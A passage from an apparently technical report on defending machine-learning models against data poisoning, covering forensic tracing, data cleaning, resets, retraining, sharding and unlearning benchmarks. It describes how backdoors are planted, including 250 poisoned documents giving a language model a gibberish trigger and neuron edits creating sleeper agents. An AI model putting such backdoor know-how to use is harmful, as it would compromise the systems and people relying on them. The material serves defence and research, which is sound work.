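3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
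4. Give the copy the input that produced the wrong answer. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, mark the cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Split what remains and repeat, until no more clusters turn out to be innocent.

The condition in step 4 is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

where F is the original model, F⁻ is the copy that has forgotten the cluster, xₐ is the input and yₐ is the wrong answer. The loss ℓ is low when the model is confident in yₐ. In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the loss began at 0.09 on average. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poison, so the two cases were easy to tell apart.

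Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering images and malware. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples they flagged as poisoned were in fact poisoned, and they found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. On one GPU, a trace took 11 minutes for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and about three and a half hours for 2.6 million face photographs.

The missed poisoned examples seem to have contributed little to the attack. In a test with a pair of glasses as the trigger, removing them and repeating the attack lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of poisoned examples was removed at random. Attackers who tried to hide their poison among clean data mostly weakened their own attacks. In one case, the backdoor's success rate dropped to 28% while precision fell only to 95.9%.

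The operator can also use a trace to choose a restore point. If the earliest poisoned headline arrived on 9 March, the 1 March copy is the newest that could be clean. Going back one more copy may be wise, since the trace could have missed earlier poisoned data.

The method needs the complete training set, which for a model that has been learning for years means every month's data. Shan and colleagues traced models trained on one fixed dataset, so their results may not fully apply to a model updated many times. Each trace finds only the poison that caused the mistake under investigation, so a second backdoor would remain. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker could craft a mistake that makes an innocent contributor look guilty. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and that the operator keep tamper-proof records of where the data came from.

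Other researchers have improved the tracing step. Methods that estimate each example's influence on a prediction often rank poison too low. *Certified and Forensic Defenses against Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Hammoudeh, 2023) links this to training loss, because once a model fits an example very well, the example's gradient becomes tiny and its estimated influence shrinks. Correcting for this improved the ranking score by up to 25 times in a test with 150 planted images among about 10,000. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies forensics to federated learning, where the aim is to find the malicious clients.

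### Cleaning from a few verified examples

A few confirmed poisoned examples can help the operator find the rest. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cleaned the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 using only 22 verified images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. The attacks were clean-label, meaning that the attacker alters images slightly but leaves their labels correct, so neither the image nor the label looks wrong.

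Twenty-two images are far too few to train a detector. Han and colleagues instead train a network on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. They then compare each suspect image with the verified ones:

score = (sum of exp(τ · similarity) over the verified poisons) / (sum of exp(τ · similarity) over all verified images)

The constant τ, which the network learns in training, controls how strongly the closest matches dominate the score. The method removes any image with a score of at least 0.5. An image that is equally similar to all 22 images gets a score of 2/22, or about 0.09, so the method keeps it. Suppose an image has one similarity value for both poisons and another for all 20 clean images. The method removes it only if the value for the poisons is higher than the value for the clean images by at least ln(10)/τ.

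Han and colleagues tested the method against three attacks that each used 500 poisoned images to change the model's answer on one chosen photograph. It found 480 to 500 of the poisoned images on average, and also removed about 270 to 505 clean images, at most 1% of the data. Without a defence, the two stronger attacks worked in 75% to 100% of trials. After cleaning, one never worked and the other worked in at most 5% of trials.

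Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points, and it fell most when the model trained from scratch. The missing images are probably not the main reason, because a rival method that removed fewer than 250 images in those tests lost about as much accuracy.

Backdoors were harder to remove. Cleaning reduced the success rates of four attacks from at least 89% to between 13% and 46%. An attacker who can try more than once could still use a backdoor that works 46% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the method found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but that was enough to reduce the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

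The method is fast enough to run at every scheduled recovery. The network needs training only once, which takes about 30 minutes, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes. The choice of verified images matters more than their number. When Han and colleagues picked these images at random instead of evenly across classes, the method wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

Getting the verified images is likely to be the hard part. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of clean-label poison, so someone looking through the data may not find two examples. They suggest forensics and incident response as sources, and a trace from one known mistake could supply the images. They did not test the method with a poisoned image in the "clean" part of the verified set, or against poison designed to evade it, for example by making the poisoned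 images less alike. They tested only images, so a text classifier like the news site's would need its own trial.

### Resetting models that adapt all the time

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model adjusts its weights on every batch of inputs instead of monthly, without access to the correct answers. A common method, Tent, adjusts the model to make it more confident in its predictions. This helps at first when fog or a dirty lens changes the images, but it also reinforces the model's mistakes.

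Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images with slowly changing corruptions. In the medium-difficulty streams, a standard network that never adapted classified 17.3% of the images correctly, while Tent averaged 1.4%. Resetting the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, and then continuing to adapt raised accuracy to 38.9%, compared with 35.4% for the best existing method. A method that restored a random 0.1% of the weights at every step reached 7.7%.

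A reset like this avoids the problem of detection lag, because the original weights predate every input the deployed model has received, so none of those inputs can have poisoned them. However, the model also loses everything useful it has learned since deployment. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports significant drops in accuracy immediately after each reset. In the results from Press and colleagues, a network that only normalised its internal values to each batch, without changing any weights, scored 27.9% on the medium streams. Their model restarts from roughly this level after a reset, about 11 points below its average.

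Resetting less often reduces this cost but gives errors more time to build up, and the best interval seems to depend on the adaptation method. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), mean accuracy was 7.7% with a reset interval of 1,000 and between 34.8% and 35.9% with intervals of 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000. The paper's own method instead resets the model when it seems close to collapse and restores only some of its layers, which raised the mean to 38.3%.

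*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) also resets on evidence of drift, and gained 2 to 3 points over fixed resets on the medium streams. Even ideally timed resets may not be the best approach. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) timed some resets to match each change of corruption exactly, and its own method, which adapts continuously, still made fewer errors.

Press and colleagues tested corruptions such as blur and noise, not inputs chosen by an attacker, so their accuracy figures are not evidence of protection against poisoning. Resets do limit the influence of any one malicious batch to at most one interval. But an attacker who knows the schedule could send a malicious batch just after each reset and influence the model for nearly all of every interval. Resets triggered by drift are less predictable, but an attacker might keep the drift just below the trigger,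 or set it off repeatedly to stop the model from adapting.

### Restore points that are already poisoned

Resets and rollbacks both depend on the oldest copy being clean, but many operators start from a model or dataset that somebody else published. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents, which write and run software, to execute an attacker's code. If the model was already poisoned when the operator downloaded it, no copy in the archive is old enough to satisfy the retention rule.

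An attacker may not need to poison any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, one with a backdoor. Tracing the training data would not find such an edit, and Shan and colleagues exclude attacks that change the weights directly. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect the unusual edits, so it may be worth inspecting a downloaded model's weights before saving it as a restore point.

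Further training can't reliably replace that inspection. Microsoft cites work by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors from language models. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can show whether a checkpoint has changed since the operator saved it, but not whether it was already poisoned. An operator who no longer trusts the base model needs another one from an independent source and has to repeat all the later training on it.

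## Retraining from scratch or in parts

If the operator has no clean copy of the model, or only one too old to be useful, the next option is to remove the poison from the training data and retrain. Retraining can remove every trace of an attack from any type of model if the operator has found all the poison.

### What retraining guarantees

Retraining meets the strictest definition of recovery given earlier if the operator removes all of the poison P and restarts from a point that P never influenced. The new model then has exactly the same distribution as A(D), the model that the training procedure A would produce from the clean data D alone.

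*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this guarantee for people who want a company to delete their data. It leaves poisoning out of scope because the guarantee is stricter than a poisoned model needs. But poisoning is harder to undo in another way because attackers, unlike people who ask for deletion, don't identify their own data.

Retraining can safely start from fresh random weights, or from a pretrained base if nobody poisoned it, but not from the deployed model. Training settings that the operator tuned on poisoned data also carry some of its influence, although a backdoor is unlikely to survive through them.

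Retraining only on headlines from trusted contributors can also satisfy the guarantee if all the poison came from other accounts. The new model then has the same distribution as one trained on a smaller clean dataset.

### When some of the poison remains

Suppose the operator finds only part of the poison, F. Retraining then produces a model from the distribution of

A(D ∪ (P \ F))

where P \ F is the poison that the operator missed. This is exactly what the attacker would have achieved by submitting only those examples, so retraining works only if the leftover poison is too weak to succeed as an attack. Scheduled retraining therefore needs a new search of the whole archive each time, preferably with better detectors than last time.

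In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the poison a defender has to find. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 by turning a few pixels in the bottom-right corner white and changing the label to class zero. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images at random, retrained the model and measured its accuracy on test images with the same white pixels.

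Retraining brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poisoned images had been identified. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the data. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they initially poisoned only 0.2% of the data, so it isn't surprising that the remaining images preserved the backdoor.

In another test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. This time retraining helped steadily more as the share of swapped labels identified rose. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences by how much the corrupted examples have in common. A backdoor is a simple rule, such as "white corner means class zero", which a model can learn from a few examples and apply to every image with the trigger. Random labelling errors follow no rule, so one the operator misses does little damage beyond its own example.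 Swapped cats and dogs fall in between.

### Why retraining scored 40.68%

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) compared retraining with its own method, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the identified poison. The experiments used the same white-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, and varied the share of poisoned images identified from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. They also tested each method when given just one poisoned image.

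Their score is the model's accuracy on triggered test images, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the poison.

| Poison identified | No action | Retraining | Potion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 100%, averaged | 18.24% | 40.68% | 93.72% |
| All of it | 18.24% | 99.99% | 94.50% |
| One image | 18.24% | 19.49% | 68.01% |

The 40.68% is retraining's average score over ten cases in which the defender has found different shares of the poison, not the share of the poison that retraining removes. A model that nobody has repaired scores 18.24%, partly because some triggered images belong to class zero. Retraining scores almost 100% when the defender has found all the poison, but averages only about 34% over the other nine shares. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which shares the benchmark includes, and it would have been higher if most of them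 had been above 90%.

Potion lowered clean accuracy by 1.41 percentage points on average, while retraining left it almost unchanged. Operators who are confident they have found all the poison should probably still retrain.

The gap between the methods was much smaller for one trigger, a faint wave pattern that the model had not learned well. When Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup overlaid it on photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, retraining scored 65.11% and Potion 68.00%. The model already scored 43.93% with no action, so there was less of a backdoor to remove.

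Newer results support the same conclusion. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with three types of corruption (random labelling errors, swapped classes and a backdoor), varying the share of corrupted data identified across ten levels. The model classified 53.61% of the corrupted inputs correctly after retraining, 81.16% after their method and 35.33% with no action. Accuracy on clean inputs was about 90.5% for both methods. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining is no longer the gold standard when manipulated data may remain.

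These benchmarks may underestimate how well retraining works after a good forensic search, because they use a random sample of the poison as the identified examples. When Shan and colleagues traced poison from a wrong answer, the few examples they missed contributed much less to the attack than the same number chosen at random. But if an attacker designs some examples to be both effective and hard to find, the missed examples could contribute more than a random selection.

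### How much poison an operator can afford to miss

Poisoning a language model seems to take a fixed number of documents. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

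The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

If leftover documents behave like a new, smaller attack, an operator who faces this backdoor should aim to miss no more than 100. When the attacker has planted N documents, that requires an identified share of at least

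1 − 100/N

This comes to 60% for 250 documents, 80% for 500 and 99% for 10,000. An attacker who knows that a detector finds 99% of poisoned documents could plant 25,000 and still expect 250 to remain. An attack that large would be easier to notice, and the detector might do better once it had more examples to compare.

Adding clean data before retraining probably won't help much. In a separate test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones. Whether the attack worked still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples.

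The threshold of 100 is a rough guide, since nobody tested between 100 and 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and more complex ones may need more documents. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the safety training that companies do afterwards.

### Finding enough poison for retraining to work

An operator who has found some of the poison can use it to look for the rest, as in the earlier example with two verified poisoned images. Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the identified set is small, the data has many dimensions and the manipulation is hard to detect. Recent detectors have still found a large enough share of the poison for retraining to work well, at least on images.

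*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 30 verified clean images per class and a model trained on the suspect data. For each suspect image, it tries to reproduce the model's internal features as a weighted average of the features of clean images from the same class. The residual is the part the average can't reproduce. An unusual but harmless image may also have a large residual, so the method looks for a class in which many residuals point in the same direction, as they should if the images share a trigger.

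Across twelve attacks on three datasets, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. Retraining without the flagged images brought the average attack success rate below 1%. Clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of what it would have been after removing only the poisoned images and all of them.

The method assumes that the attacker targets a single class, and the main tests covered only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time. The verified images could also be expensive to collect. With 41 categories, the news site would need 1,230 verified headlines, and nobody has shown that the method works on text.

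In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) filter pairs of images and text without training the model first. They look for phrases that recur suspiciously often and for examples whose images and texts have very different neighbours. Across 19 combinations of attack and training task, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. In 13 of them, the attack worked at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data.

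The filter failed against some attackers who had designed their poison to evade it. It also removed clean examples from unpoisoned datasets, which is a drawback for scheduled recovery because the filter would run every time, whether or not there had been an attack. At a removal rate of 5.4%, the news site would lose about 146 good headlines from each month's data.

Like Shan and colleagues' method, *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from a wrong answer by the model. It can trace the poisoned training data from as few as one affected test example, and retraining without that data removed several different attacks. But if nobody has triggered a backdoor, the operator has no wrong answer to start from.

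### Retraining only the affected parts

Even with a complete list of the poison, retraining the whole model may be expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues developed a cheaper method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The operator has to set it up before the attack:

1. Divide the training data into S separate parts, called shards.
2. Train one model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
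3. Within each shard, add the data in R slices. Train on the first slice and save the model, then train on the first two slices and save it again, and so on.
4. To answer a query, let the S models vote.

To remove an example, the operator goes back to the model saved just before the slice containing it was added and repeats the training from there without the example. The other shards' models were not trained on the example, so they need no changes. As with full retraining, the guarantee is therefore exact for the removed examples, but any poison left in a shard still influences that shard's new model.

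If an example is equally likely to be in any slice, restarting from a saved model takes on average about two-thirds as long as retraining the whole shard. The average is more than half because each step trains on all the slices so far, so later steps take longer. If a shard has several poisoned examples, the operator must restart from the earliest affected slice. The operator must also store a model for every slice, which comes to 1,000 models for 20 shards of 50 slices each.

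The number of shards that need retraining depends on how widely the poison has spread. Suppose K poisoned examples each land on one of S shards at random. A given example misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The shard needs retraining in every other case. Adding up over all the shards gives the expected number to retrain:

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

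With 20 shards, one poisoned example affects one shard, ten affect about 8 and fifty affect about 18.5. Each shard holds N/S of the N training examples, so the expected number of examples to train on again is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where the last term accounts for the poisoned examples that the operator has deleted. For 50,000 images and 50 poisoned ones, this comes to about 46,100, a saving of only 8%. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time as long as K is below about 3S. At that point, roughly 95% of the shards already need retraining.

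Most of the attacks described above used at least 100 poisoned examples. If these were spread at random across 20 shards, nearly every shard would contain at least one. Using many more shards would help, but each model would then have very little data to learn from.

### The accuracy cost of smaller shards

Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards with 50 slices each on Purchase (shopping records), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The fourth column below uses the formula above to estimate the speed-up from sharding alone. Slicing probably accounts for most of the remaining speed-up.

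| Dataset | Examples removed | Measured speed-up | Expected from sharding alone | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 times | 3.0 times | Under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 times | 1.7 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 1.2 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each shard has few examples of any one class, and the separate models are much weaker than a single model trained on all the data. Averaging the models' confidence in each class, instead of counting one vote per model, recovered about four points on average. On the simpler datasets, using more than 20 shards reduced accuracy by more than five points.

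Starting every shard's model from a pretrained one reduced the loss of accuracy considerably. With ten shards of CIFAR-100 and a base model trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by about four points and top-5 accuracy by less than one. The exact guarantee then covers only the data in the shards. If the base model has a backdoor, all ten models start with it.

### Grouping data by date or source

Random assignment is a poor choice if attacks tend to be concentrated. Suppose the news site has five years of headlines and puts each calendar quarter on its own shard, making 20 shards. An attack that runs from March to August affects three shards, or 15% of the data, however many headlines the attacker submits. If the operator had assigned the same 300 bad headlines at random, they would almost certainly have reached all 20 shards. With one slice per month, the operator could also restart training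 on the January–March shard from the end of February.

Grouping by source works the same way. If each contributor's headlines go to one shard, an attacker with a single account can affect only that shard. An attacker with 50 accounts, assigned to shards at random, would again affect about 18.5 of the 20. The operator could respond by confining new accounts to a few separate shards. Bourtoule and colleagues tried something similar for privacy, grouping people by how likely they were to request deletion. On SVHN, this reduced expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

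Grouping by date could reduce accuracy more than that when the data keeps changing. A model trained only on headlines from five years ago has no information about recent politics, yet its vote counts as much as the newest model's. Bourtoule and colleagues did not test shards divided by date, so the size of this loss is unclear. The operator could drop the oldest models from the vote, which can also provide a guarantee against undetected poison, as a later section explains.

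### What full retraining costs

Retraining a small model from scratch takes so little time that sharding is hardly worth doing. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup retrained their CIFAR-10 network in 141 seconds on one consumer graphics card. A larger network for CIFAR-100 took roughly half an hour. The news site's classifier could probably be retrained every quarter, or even every month.

Retraining the largest language model in the 250-document study from scratch would cost about $42,000, assuming a GPU price of $3 an hour. The model has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this model needs about 2 × 10²² operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 14,000 hours.

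If the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the cost of training grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 410,000 GPU-hours, or $1.2 million. Quarterly retraining would cost nearly $5 million a year. Many commercial models are trained on far more text for their size, and these estimates leave out failed runs, later fine-tuning and testing.

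An operator who only fine-tunes somebody else's base model can avoid most of this expense by going back to the base model and repeating the fine-tuning on cleaned data. This is often the most practical way to retrain from a trusted point, provided the base model is trustworthy.

Retraining is impossible if the operator no longer has the training data. For this case, *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a correction that uses a small set of new examples imitating the suspected corruption, but the result only approximates the model that clean training would have produced.

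## Removing poisoned examples without full retraining

Unlearning methods adjust the existing model to remove the effect of chosen training examples, which is usually much faster than training a new one. A few come with a proof that the result is close to what retraining would have produced, but most don't, and the methods without a proof have done badly in tests on poisoned models.

### A single corrective step

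Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, proved such a guarantee for linear classifiers, which score each input by a weighted sum of its features. Training finds the weights w* at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. Taking some examples away changes the bowl slightly and moves its lowest point. One step of Newton's method estimates the new position from the slope and curvature at the old one:

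w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the removed examples' part of the gradient at w*, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data.

Suppose the news site estimates the average reading time from 100 readings and gets 62 seconds, then learns that ten of them are fake and average 80 seconds. With a squared loss, Δ is 10 × (62 − 80) = −180 and H is 90, so the new estimate is 62 − 180/90 = 60 seconds, which is exactly the average of the other 90 readings.

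The step is exact for a squared loss. In logistic regression, a common way to train linear classifiers, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step lands slightly away from the minimum. Guo and colleagues measure this error by the gradient left after the step, which would be zero at the minimum.

Even a small error left in the weights after a removal could reveal what the operator removed. If a feature appears in only one training example, a regularised model trained without that example gives the feature a weight of zero, so any other weight reveals that the example was in the training data. The operator therefore adds a random term, bᵀw, to the loss when first training the model. This shifts the trained weights unpredictably, which masks the errors left by later removals.

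The guarantee is that, for any set S of possible models,

P(recovered model is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The retrained model here has its own random term. If ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution.

For poisoning, S can be the set of models on which a given trigger works. If the trigger would still work on 1% of retrained models, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 it works on at most 2.73% of recovered models. Like retraining, certified removal covers only the poison that the operator has identified.

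### The error budget

Errors from successive removals add up, and the random term can hide only so much. Guo and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running total of upper bounds on the errors and compares it with a budget of

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

and σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers in b. If the next removal would take the total over the budget, the operator retrains from scratch on the remaining data, with a new random term, and the total starts again from zero.

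Suppose the budget is 0.1 and each batch of removed examples adds 0.012. Eight batches bring the total to 0.096, and a ninth would bring it to 0.108, so the news site has to retrain at the ninth. If it removes one batch a month, it will retrain every nine months. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so a budget of 0.1 requires a σ of about 0.44. Doubling σ would double the budget and allow sixteen batches, but the extra noise would make the classifier less accurate.

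This schedule depends on how much poison the operator removes, so undiscovered poison doesn't use up the budget. An operator who finds no poison never has to retrain, however long an attack has lasted. The budget therefore can't replace a fixed recovery interval.

Real batches also vary in how much they use. For logistic regression on inputs scaled to length one or less, the worst-case bound for removing m of n examples together is

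m² / (λ²(n − m))

where λ is the strength of the regularisation. With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.01, removing a single example would use the entire budget of 0.1, and removing ten together would use a hundred times that. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate a bound from the actual data at each removal. On handwritten digits it was several orders of magnitude lower than the worst case, though still far above the true error.

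Unusual examples use more of the budget. Among the digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest corrections, while typical ones needed very little. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld exploited this in *Hard to Forget* by designing poison that produces a large error when the operator removes it, which forces retraining sooner. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), this "slow-down attack" significantly impeded unlearning in experiments. The attack wastes the operator's time but doesn't bring the removed poison back, because the operator retrains without it.

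### Which models the proof covers

The proof requires a convex loss with regularisation, as in least-squares or logistic regression. It doesn't cover deep networks, whose losses have many local minima. A common workaround is to train a linear classifier on features from a fixed, pretrained network and apply the method only to the classifier. The guarantee then doesn't extend to poison in the pretrained network.

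Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of ten types of scene. Allowing for more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain. This saves a lot of time for a company that handles deletion requests all day, but saving two minutes hardly justifies losing five points of accuracy if an operator recovers the model only once a quarter.

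Removal saves more time when the features also take long to train. For photographs of house numbers, removal took 0.27 seconds and retraining more than an hour and a half. Guo and colleagues trained the feature network for this experiment with differential privacy, a technique that uses noise to limit the influence of each training example, so they could leave it unchanged when removing an example. But this protection weakens as more examples are removed, and the experiment allowed for only ten removals. At the strictest setting reported, accuracy was 71.2%. Most of the attacks described earlier used hundreds of poisoned examples, so this approach would probably give a weak guarantee against them.

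### Removing an old month from a model that keeps learning

Guo and colleagues assume that the operator trained the model once, on a fixed dataset. But on the news site, every update since the attack has started from a poisoned model, and the operator may have deleted the older headlines.

Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extend certified removal to models trained with the update rule from earlier sections, which has a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous parameters. They aim to match the model that the operator would have had if the poisoned months had been skipped.

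The weighted average with ρ = 0.8 illustrates the correction. Suppose a poisoned month moved the parameter from 0 to 2, and six clean months followed. Each clean update kept 80% of the remaining difference, so 2 × 0.8⁶, or about 0.52, is left. Subtracting this remainder gives exactly the value the parameter would have had without the poisoned month. The operator needs only a record of how far the model moved that month and how much of the previous value each later update kept. For larger models, that record includes the curvature of each month's loss, and the correction becomes approximate.

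A simpler option, natural forgetting, is to leave the model as it is and publish a copy with enough noise to hide whatever remains of the removed month. If the operator removes one month, the remaining difference is at most

γ = (L/λ) · ρᵏ, with ρ = λ/(λ + μ)

where k is the number of later updates, L is the steepest slope of the loss and μ is its smallest curvature. The average loss of the published model on the months that the operator keeps then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

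L · γ · (√(2d ln(1.25/δ))/ε + 1) + E(λ)

The first term covers the noise and the remaining difference, and grows with the square root of the number of parameters, d. The second term, E(λ), is the ordinary error from learning one month at a time. It includes sampling error and the loss of earlier knowledge, and it doesn't shrink to zero with more data because the months differ.

Both terms depend on λ, so choosing it involves a tradeoff between removing poison and keeping earlier knowledge. If λ is 4μ, ρ is 0.8, and γ falls from 0.25 L/μ just after the poisoned month to 0.017 L/μ a year later. If λ is 19μ, ρ is 0.95, and γ falls only from 0.053 to 0.028 L/μ. The stronger penalty reduces the poison's initial effect on the model, but that effect fades more slowly. The penalty that best preserves earlier months may therefore be a poor choice for removing old poison.

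Hu and colleagues' assumptions allow for non-convex losses, where μ can be negative. If μ is negative, ρ is greater than 1, so the bound on natural forgetting grows with every update. The proof still holds, but the bound is of little use for an attack that began long ago.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 30 tasks and trained a three-layer classifier on features from a pretrained network, removing some of the tasks during training.

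| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory | Final distance from retrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 951 s | 932 MB | 0 |
| Stored curvature, detailed | 269 s | 5,679 MB | 0.0087 |
| Stored curvature, one number per parameter | 284 s | 1,130 MB | 0.0094 |
| The same, with older records discarded | 278 s | 1,114 MB | 0.0451 |
| Natural forgetting | 261 s | 974 MB | 0.0835 |

Natural forgetting makes no corrections, so its 261 seconds were presumably all ordinary training. If so, the other methods' corrections took 8 to 23 seconds, compared with about 690 seconds for retraining. After Hu and colleagues added the noise needed for the guarantee, the methods that use stored curvature were still almost as accurate as retraining.

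The order of removals also affects the final error. With detailed curvature, the error was about half as large when each removal covered only tasks learned since the previous removal as when the same removals came in a mixed order. A site that finds and removes each quarter's poison at the end of the quarter would have the better order. A long detection lag disrupts this order because the operator discovers an old attack after correcting for a newer one. Discarding older records makes the problem worse because only natural forgetting can then reduce the effect of old poison.

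Hu and colleagues removed ordinary tasks, not poisoned ones, and always removed a whole task. On the news site, that would mean losing 2,700 good headlines to get rid of 50 bad ones, although they say the method extends readily to single examples. The basic version's guarantee covers only the published copy. The internal model, from which the next update starts, may still contain traces of the removed data. Another version in their paper protects the internal model too.

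### Tests on real poison

In both sets of experiments, the corrections changed only the last part of a network. Most methods for correcting a whole deep network come with no proof that they work, so they have to be judged by tests.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training. The models were an image classifier, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model GPT-2, with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. There were four kinds of attack:

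- An indiscriminate attack altered 750 to 1,250 images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy.
- A targeted attack made small changes to 750 images so that the classifier would get one chosen test image wrong.
- A backdoor attack changed the labels of up to 355 reviews containing the word "Disney", which became the trigger.
- A Gaussian attack added random noise to some of the training examples. This has little effect on accuracy, but it leaves a trace that the attacker can measure.

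Unlearning worked best against the indiscriminate attack. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| Retraining only the last three layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
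| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A retrained model scored 89.24%, so continued training recovered most of the lost accuracy. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to imitate the original on clean data and differ from it on poisoned data, also helped a lot. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate attacks, but that seems too harsh given these figures. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the poisoned data, reduced the classifier to random guessing.

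The other attacks were harder to undo. Continued training kept the image classifier accurate but did little to remove targeted or Gaussian poison. Gradient ascent removed some of both but lowered the classifier's accuracy by well over ten points, and it didn't bring a similar improvement on GPT-2. No method came close to matching retraining across all the attacks, and Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently offers "limited benefit over retraining".

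The targeted attack failed on 71.2% of the chosen test images even before any unlearning. Those images can't be used to test whether unlearning works, so the conclusion about targeted poison is based only on the remaining 28.8%.

*MUBox* (2025) also gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, in tests using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Against flipped labels, a method that pushes many of the model's weights towards zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and preserving accuracy. Another method, PGU, maintained accuracy with 2,500 poisoned examples but not with 5,000. The results varied considerably with the type of attack, as they did in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues.

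### Passing a privacy test without removing the poison

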